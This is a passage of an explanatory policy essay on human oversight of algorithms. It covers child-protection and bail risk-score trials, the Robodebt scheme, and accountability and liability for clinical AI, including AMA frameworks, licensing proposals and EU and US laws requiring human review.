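None of these comparisons shows whether children were safer. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested this in a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings to decide which reports to investigate. The teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for randomly chosen families, indicating the chance that a child would enter foster care within two years. They did not see a score for the other families. The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022.

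The researchers measured harm with statewide hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families. Access to the score reduced hospital admissions for injury by 21%, or about 3 per 100 children. A difference at least this large would occur about 7% of the time if the score had no effect (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), but the researchers had not specified in advance how to combine them. An earlier version of *Better Together?* reported a 29% fall in injuries. The trial is good evidence that the score helped, but the true effect could easily be smaller than 21%.

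The score seems to have helped the teams choose better which families to investigate. Surprisingly, they did not investigate more families overall, or more of those with high scores. But among children whose families they chose not to investigate, later harm was somewhat lower when the teams had the score. Their notes also mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes slightly more often. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved the teams from piecing together a family's history, which left more attention for the new allegation. The score did not take the allegation into account, so the workers always had information to add. Nearly all the improvement came from complicated cases, such as those in which the notes expressed uncertainty.

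A high score can also be a poor reason to investigate. As with livers, the person at greatest risk is not always the one who would benefit most:

benefit of investigating = expected harm without an investigation − expected harm with one

The score is a guide only to a family's risk. A family that an investigator visited last month may be at high risk and still gain little from another visit. In Colorado, 30% of the children with the highest score had been through an investigation in the previous year.

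The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, partly because state law requires investigations of some families with low scores. Grimon and Mills estimated how the algorithm would have performed alone, using assumptions that favoured it. Teams with the score still did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Grimon and Mills therefore overstate their findings when they claim in the abstract that people and the algorithm together would outperform automation.

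In a second trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) randomised supervisors' access to a risk score for 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors had the score, more of the children at highest predicted risk entered foster care or received services, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities. These supervisors seem to have acted on high scores, while the Colorado teams used the score mainly as background. The fall in later reports is harder to interpret than a fall in hospital visits, because the number of reports depends on who is watching the child, and foster care changes that.

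### Bail and the outcomes nobody sees

At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial and on what conditions. Risk scores estimate the chance that the defendant, if released, will miss court or commit a crime before the trial. Comparing judges' decisions with the scores is hard because no one can observe what detained defendants would have done if released.

Suppose a strict judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss court. Nobody knows how many of the 30 in jail would have missed court, so the rate if all 100 had been released could be anywhere from 14% to 44%. If an algorithm would have released ten of those 30, the court's records cannot show whether those ten would have come to court.

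Many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, which offers a partial solution. Suppose a lenient judge gets 100 similar defendants and releases 90, of whom 20 miss court. If she would release everyone the strict judge would, the 20 extra people she releases account for the extra missed hearings:

rate among the extra releases = (20 − 14) ÷ (90 − 70) = 30%

So about 30% of the people jailed only by the strict judge would have missed court. The calculation gives no information about the last ten defendants, whom neither judge releases. It also fails if the judges disagree about which defendants are risky, and not just about how many to release.

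*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) developed new methods for this problem and applied them to one US city. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have done, and most made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. By the review formula, most judges in the study would have made fewer errors if they had never overridden the algorithm.

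Judges should consider more than accuracy. A judge might release a mother with a high risk score because nobody else can look after her baby, which is a defensible trade-off even if she then misses court. Overrides made for reasons unrelated to risk would look random in this kind of analysis. But if this city is typical, judges who believe they can spot dangerous defendants that the algorithm misses are usually wrong. The minority who succeed are noticing something useful, and courts could try to find out what it is.

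To test how a score changes decisions, Kosuke Imai and colleagues randomised whether a judge in Wisconsin received the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used bail score. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), they report preliminary results in which the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. It appeared to make the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men whom it classed as risky, and it had no substantial effect on racial differences. They also found that the score's recommendations may be too severe unless a community places great weight on avoiding missed hearings and new crimes. As with a treatment threshold, better predictions would not determine how much weight to give those outcomes.

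The trial involved only one judge, so it is weak evidence about judges in general. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) points out that the trial also had no group in which decisions followed the score alone, which makes the score hard to evaluate by itself. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a new randomised trial in Utah to compare judges alone, judges with the score, and the score alone.

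Recommendations can also influence judges without giving them new information. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive explicit recommendations. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that recommendations change the consequences judges face for certain decisions. For example, a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime may face less blame if the algorithm recommended release.

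### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme largely removed officials' judgement from the calculation of welfare debts. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared the income that people on benefits had reported with annual figures from the tax office, then sent debt notices to those who seemed to have been overpaid. Benefits depend on income in each fortnight, which the annual figures do not show, so the scheme used an average:

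assumed fortnightly income = annual income ÷ 26

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the tax year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The scheme spreads her annual income of A$26,000 evenly, which puts A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 when she earned nothing. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned, she appears to owe 13 × A$500, or A$6,500, although she owes nothing. An official who looked at her payslips would see the mistake immediately.

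The error was not rare. An expert who examined the practice for the royal commission on the scheme wrote in The Conversation that averaging assumes stable earnings all year, which is unlikely for students and people without standard full-time hours. The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced the averaged debts to zero.

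In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the prime minister quoted the commission's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

People could have stopped the scheme much earlier. Tribunals rejected income averaging in numerous individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, and The New Daily reports evidence that bureaucrats ignored serious questions about whether the scheme was legal. Adding an official to approve each notice might not have helped much, because with hundreds of notices to review and no payslips to check, she would probably have approved nearly all of them. She would have needed the facts of each case, and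 the government would have needed to stop using income averaging once tribunals had found it wrong.

### Whether human oversight excuses bad tools

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that requiring a person to oversee an algorithm can make matters worse. Many policies allow governments to use algorithms in important decisions only if a person has some control over the result, and some laws give people a right to human involvement. These policies assume that the person can catch the algorithm's mistakes. If she can't, the policy reduces scrutiny of a flawed tool without fixing it. An agency can answer complaints about a biased score by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, then blame that person when the decision is wrong. Before an agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm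 is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, and to get democratic approval.

The bail results support him, since relying on those judges to correct the algorithm would mostly have added errors. The child protection results are the strongest evidence against him. Screeners in Allegheny County caught many scores that were too low, and the teams in Colorado seem to have protected children better with the score than without it. These workers had information that the tool lacked, but judges at bail hearings often do too, so this cannot fully explain the difference. The Colorado workers also decided in teams, and Grimon and Mills found signs that larger teams made fairer decisions with the score. However, team size was not randomised, and no trial has compared teams with individuals doing the same work.

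The child protection studies count against the view that oversight of government algorithms cannot work, but they are compatible with Green's proposal, because he wants agencies to have evidence such as a randomised trial before they rely on oversight. The studies also do not resolve his concern about the tools themselves, since a screener who can disregard one family's old arrest record still cannot change a county's decision to include arrests in every family's score.

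### Language models and case files

The child protection scores come from simpler statistical models that use coded records. In Colorado, the text of new allegations was not on the state's servers, so developers could not use it. A language model could process such text, and researchers already use these models on case text. Grimon and Mills used one to sort the notes from about 11,000 referrals into 131 topics. The *Triage Score* study uses generative AI to account for what judges read in affidavits, the sworn statements that give the reasons for an arrest.

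A child protection tool that read the allegation would probably predict better, and it might point out a detail that a tired worker missed. But it would remove much of the workers' advantage over the tool. Grimon and Mills think that withholding some information from the tool reminded workers that their own diligence and expertise mattered.

An agency could instead have a language model summarise the family's old records and leave the team to assess the new allegation. This would build on what seems to have helped in Colorado, but it would need its own trial, because a summary can include made-up details, as g-AMIE's notes sometimes did. If a summary wrongly listed an assault conviction for the father, a worker who read only the summary would have no reason to doubt it. The father might notice the error at once if someone showed him the summary before the decision.

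## Accountability, liability and law

Once Marcus and his urologist agree on a plan, someone has to be responsible if it goes badly. Parsons, who told the story of Marcus and Tomás, thinks this responsibility is the part of medicine that doctors will keep.

### Owning the risk of a decision

*The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) summarises an *Annals of Internal Medicine* commentary by Parsons and Adam Rodman, a physician at Harvard Medical School. They argue that an AI system cannot answer for departing from a treatment guideline, however accurate it becomes, because it has nothing to lose. They accept that AI already matches or exceeds doctors at some tasks, such as diagnosing written cases. But choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept. A good doctor will sometimes depart from a guideline to suit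 the patient, as Tomás's doctor might, and someone must answer for that decision.

They also think having to answer for a decision changes how a clinician makes it. A doctor who expects to see the patient again will consider which choices would preserve their relationship if things went badly. Tomás's doctor, for example, has a good reason to warn him that the cancer may spread, because she will have to face him if it does.

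Parsons and Rodman add that ownership "is real only when the clinician still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in the outcome. A physician who glances at g-AMIE's plan and sends it may be legally responsible for it, but by this standard she does not own it. She does not have to redo all of the AI's work, though. Marcus's urologist could accept a tool's estimate of the risk of spread and still own the decision, as long as she worked out with him what the estimate meant for his choice.

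The claim about incentives is less convincing, because having a stake can also make decisions worse. Doctors who fear lawsuits sometimes order tests and treatments their patients don't need, which is known as defensive medicine. Marcus's urologist might recommend surgery because a patient whose untreated cancer spreads seems more likely to sue than one who signed a form accepting the risk of incontinence. Her stake would make her weigh the options differently from a system with nothing to lose, but to protect herself rather than to help Marcus.

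### Whether someone else could answer

Others can share a doctor's accountability. Her insurer usually pays if a patient wins a claim against her, and her hospital can arrange further care. The law could also make an AI developer compensate every patient its system harmed, which would give the developer a lot to lose even though the system itself would not have. The developer might also have a stronger incentive than any one doctor to prevent a repeated error, since it could correct the fault for every patient at once.

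Explaining the decision is harder to hand over to someone else. If Tomás's cancer spread, he would want to know why waiting had seemed right for him. His doctor could tell him, but a hospital manager would have to reconstruct the reasons from the notes. An AI system that had discussed the options with Tomás might well have a fuller record of them than his doctor, so this does not show that only a human can explain the decision. But Tomás may also want someone to admit a mistake and treat him differently because of it, which a transcript cannot do.

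A company's incentives also suit narrow tasks with a measurable goal better than discretionary judgements, so Parsons and Rodman's argument is much stronger for the latter. When the task is to adjust insulin towards a target glucose level, a company that pays for harm and a clinic that treats it could cover most of what a patient needs. For a choice like Tomás's, a company would learn from claims about deaths and injuries, but it would rarely hear from a man who survived treatment he had never really wanted.

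Emanuel could reply that, if AI working alone makes patients healthier, insisting on an accountable doctor harms some of them just to have someone to blame. Parsons and Rodman would then need to show that ownership improves care or that patients value it enough to accept somewhat worse results. The experiments on review measured whether doctors improved AI's answers, but none varied whether the doctor would be accountable for the outcome.

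### Responsibility without control

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that keeping a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for AI's safety from developers to doctors, who then have to answer for things they cannot control. In their thyroid example, an endocrinologist must decide whether to accept an AI tool's warning without being able to see how the tool reached it. Accepting the warning could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it and the tool is right, she could be liable for delaying the patient's cancer treatment.

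The fewer people who have checked an AI tool, the more its safe use depends on the doctor. Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that regulators treat diagnostic AI in radiology as a medical device, but that the risk scores in emergency departments are often local and unregulated. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) describes a widely used sepsis model from Epic that missed 67% of the patients with sepsis in an outside test. The FDA had not cleared the model, so only the hospitals oversaw it, which left their doctors as the main safeguard against its errors.

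In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person with limited control over an automated system may absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and its makers. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to fly by hand in conditions for which they had little practice. They made serious mistakes, but concentrating on those makes it easy to overlook how automation had left them unprepared.

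Guidance for US doctors has tended to leave responsibility with them. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the boards that license and discipline doctors, made human accountability a main theme of its guidance on AI (FSMB (2024)). According to Law360, the guidance holds doctors responsible even if a hospital or other employer supplied the AI. In Europe, the rules are often unclear. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability* cites a World Health Organization survey in which only four countries in the region had standards for who is liable when an AI system makes an error.

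British law also makes doctors easier to sue than developers. *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) reports a warning from Medical Protection, an organisation that supports doctors facing claims, that doctors could become a "liability sink". A patient can sue a developer for negligence, but must show that the developer's carelessness caused the harm, which is difficult with a complicated AI system. Product liability law would remove the need to prove carelessness, but in England and Wales it generally does not cover standalone software, though it does cover AI built into a physical product. A patient harmed by faulty software in an insulin pump might therefore have an easier claim than one harmed by the same software on a doctor's screen. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, plans to review these rules.

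Parsons and Rodman's view is compatible with this criticism if doctors answer for the choices they make with patients and developers answer for faults in their software. Suppose a software fault makes a tool estimate the risk that Marcus's cancer will spread at 5% when it should be 30%, and he and his urologist choose surveillance after a careful discussion. If the cancer spreads, she should explain what happened and arrange his treatment, but the developer should pay compensation because she could not have noticed the fault. If the estimate was correct but she never asked Marcus how he felt about waiting, the failure is hers.

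### Whom jurors blame

In the United States, a jury often decides whether a doctor was negligent, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) gave 2,000 adults one of four versions of a story in which a patient came to harm. An AI system recommended either standard or nonstandard care, and the physician either followed the advice or rejected it. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged physicians who followed it less harshly than those who rejected it. When it recommended nonstandard care, rejecting the advice gave physicians no similar protection.

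The two results are consistent if jurors credit doctors both for following usual practice and for following AI. A doctor who accepts a standard recommendation gets both kinds of credit, and one who rejects it gets neither. If the recommendation is nonstandard, she gets one kind whether she accepts or rejects it.

Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) looked at missed diagnoses in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. They told 1,334 US adults about a radiologist whose patient was suing after a missed brain bleed or cancer, and varied what an AI system had found on the same scan. These are the percentages who thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care in the brain bleed case:

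| What participants read | Radiologist at fault (%) |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56 |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50 |
| AI found the bleed | 73 |
| AI found the bleed, but half of its positive findings are wrong | 49 |

When the AI also missed the bleed, this protected the radiologist little, if at all, since a difference of six points could easily be due to chance. When the AI was right and the radiologist disagreed with it, this added 17 points. These results fit Elish's idea fairly well, because little of the blame shifted to the AI when it made the same mistake, but the radiologist's blame increased when the AI was right. A radiologist who expects this has a reason to accept warnings she believes are wrong, and some of her patients would then have needless scans or biopsies.

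Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms removed the extra blame in this case, though it made much less difference in the cancer case. Courts could therefore judge more fairly by hearing evidence about the tool's error rates. The participants answered individually online, without hearing experts or deliberating, so real juries might reach different verdicts. Like real jurors, the participants knew that the bleed was there, which makes it easy to think that the doctor should have listened to the warning.

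### The American Medical Association's frameworks

The AMA published two frameworks in October 2026 that would divide responsibility more deliberately. The first, released on 13 October, covers agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Its central principle, according to a National Law Review article co-written by Kallur, is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence". Under the framework, healthcare providers would determine what function the AI performs, what evidence shows it can perform that function, what happens if it fails, what it is allowed to do, who oversees it, and who is responsible for the outcome.

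For example, a clinic that wanted an AI agent to adjust blood pressure drugs would first define which patients and drugs it could handle. The clinic would look for evidence from similar patients, and require more evidence if a mistake could put someone in hospital. It might then let the agent make small changes alone but require a doctor's approval for larger ones, and revise those limits as results came in. The AMA would assign accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. By those criteria, the endocrinologist would be accountable for how she examined the thyroid, and the developer for faults she could not detect.

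This principle allows AI systems to gain independence, which seems more flexible than the ACP's position that they should be limited to a supportive role. However, another AMA statement clearly distinguishes AI as a tool from the practice of medicine, so the association presumably does not expect AI to gain all of a doctor's authority. The framework is not binding and largely leaves providers to decide how much evidence is enough, so a hospital that is short of doctors may accept relatively little.

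The second framework, released on 29 October, concerns liability. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that it splits responsibility between physicians, developers and health systems, and targets vendors' indemnification clauses. These are contract terms in which one party agrees to cover another's legal losses, so a hospital that signs one in a vendor's favour can have to pay even when the vendor is at fault. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that protecting patients requires everyone involved to be accountable for their own part.

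On 9 November, the AMA's House of Delegates voted to seek laws that would protect physicians from being sued for not using an AI tool or for rejecting its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The same policy would place liability for a defective product on its vendor, manufacturer or distributor.

Such a law would help the endocrinologist and counteract the extra blame in the juror experiment, but a broad version could leave some patients with nobody to claim against. If a physician dismissed a correct stroke warning without reading it, the vendor would owe nothing because its product worked, and the law would protect the physician because she declined the AI's advice. By the AMA's own October criteria she should be accountable, since she had the authority and the ability to prevent the harm. A narrower law could establish that rejecting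 AI advice is not in itself evidence of negligence, while leaving patients free to show that the care was negligent for other reasons. The AMA's proposal protects the doctors it represents, so legislators should also hear from patients.

### Licences and staged permission

Emanuel expects autonomous AI to outperform doctors, but he still wants it regulated. With Alon Bergman and Robert Wachter, he has proposed licensing AI in a similar way to doctors, according to Axios' *AI doctors without guardrails* (2026). They argue that the FDA's rules suit drugs and devices, but not adaptive systems with many uses. The FDA can assess whether IDx-DR detects eye disease in photographs, but it cannot test in advance every question that a patient might ask a general medical chatbot.

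The comparison with doctors is appealing because they gain independence in stages. They pass examinations, practise under supervision, and can lose their licence if they prove unsafe. For AI, the stages would need different weights. In the Oxford study, a model's exam results did not predict how well real people did with it, so supervised practice should count for more. An update could also change a licensed system overnight, which would be a bit like a different doctor taking over the licence. Suspending a popular model could stop work in hundreds of clinics on the same day, whereas suspending one doctor affects her patients, so a licensing board might hesitate to withdraw a model's licence.

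Cicero, a policy group in Austin, Texas, has written model legislation for an AI "provider". A resolution put to the AMA points to this legislation and opposes independent licences for such providers.

Utah is already trying staged permission for a narrow task, in partnership with the start-up Doctronic, whose AI system renews some prescriptions for chronic conditions. As of May 2026, the pilot was in its first phase, in which a person had to review and approve every renewal. In April, the state medical board called for the pilot to be suspended, saying it "potentially places Utah citizens at risk". The state agencies refused, citing the safeguards in their agreement with the company. On 30 July, with the pilot still moving forward, 11 organisations asked the Federation of State Medical Boards to push state boards to oppose AI renewal systems until their legality, safety and accountability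 had been reviewed further (Public Citizen, *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards*, 2026).

Doctronic's founders argue that the greatest risk is continuing to rely on a health system that cannot meet demand. They have a point, since someone who runs out of blood pressure pills while waiting for an appointment is also at risk. Renewing a prescription is fairly simple for most patients, but a doctor may also discover during a renewal that a patient has become pregnant and needs a different drug. The AI system has to ask about such changes, and the patient has to know about them and report them.

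The first phase is useful only if it produces evidence for deciding on the next. Suppose Utah wanted to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 renewal in 1,000 contained a serious error before it ended routine review. If reviewers found no serious errors in n renewals, the highest error rate consistent with that result would be about:

3 ÷ n

The state would therefore need roughly 3,000 renewals without a serious error. Since reviewers miss errors, it should also have independent experts check a sample closely and find out how those patients fared. Otherwise, the state could remove reviewers in the second phase on the basis of first-phase approvals that were too quick to catch errors.

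Medical boards are still working out their position on AI. *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (FSMB, 2026) says a group formed in May will draft recommendations or model guidelines on regulating AI in medical practice. In November, the federation and the AMA published a joint report on priorities for oversight, liability and training, according to *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI*, a release reposted by cfelixcpa (2026).

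### What the law requires of the person

Laws that require human involvement often leave the person's job vague. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* argues that regulations seem to be based on the assumption that adding a human will combine the strengths of people and machines, without explaining what the human should do. A useful test is whether a law requires the person to have the competence, time and authority to disagree, not just to be present.

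The European Union's AI Act covers most of this list. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard the output and stop the system. Cognizant explains that Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum time per case, so a hospital could appoint a well-trained radiologist and still give her too many scans to check.

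An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the deadlines for these duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The deadline is now 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Guidelines from European data protection authorities require human involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. An organisation therefore cannot comply just by having an employee click "approve", though the article's literal wording might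 allow it. The guidelines do not specify how long the person must spend on the decision.

In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder still to rely on a token human. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had produced a score for someone, and a bank then refused that person a loan. The agency argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A court might apply the same reasoning to a hospital whose doctors routinely sign off on whatever a risk score indicates, although it might treat medicine differently from credit.

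Article 22 also lets people demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result when an organisation relies on consent or a contract to automate a decision about them. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* proposes involving patients earlier, as "fellow workers" who help to interpret a system's output instead of just agreeing to it. Marcus, for instance, could point out that a recommendation of surveillance doesn't account for his sleepless nights.

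Since January 2025, California law has barred health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on the grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other professional competent in the clinical issues must make those decisions, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The law therefore requires the reviewer to have competence and authority, and implies that they need enough time to read the case.

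That last point matters because a physician can be present and do almost nothing. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process. Nobody can consider a patient's history in a second, so such a review would seemingly break the Californian rule, but a regulator would have to check how long reviewers spend on cases to detect it. TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth* reports that the AMA also opposes replacing physician review of coverage decisions with AI and wants insurers to disclose whether a qualified physician reviewed each decision.

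Illinois took a stricter approach in 2025 with a law that bars AI from conducting therapeutic conversations with clients or making independent therapeutic decisions. A licensed professional may use AI for administrative and some supporting work, but must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts and remains fully responsible for it. The licence is meant to guarantee competence, and the professional has full authority, but the law sets no minimum time for the review.

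Unlike the AMA's framework, the Illinois law does not allow AI more authority as the evidence for it improves. Even a system that had helped patients in several good trials could not treat people in Illinois. The ban does avoid the problem of therapists approving hundreds of conversations they have barely read. But someone who cannot find or afford a therapist may turn to a general chatbot that nobody markets as therapy, and then no professional is responsible for the advice.
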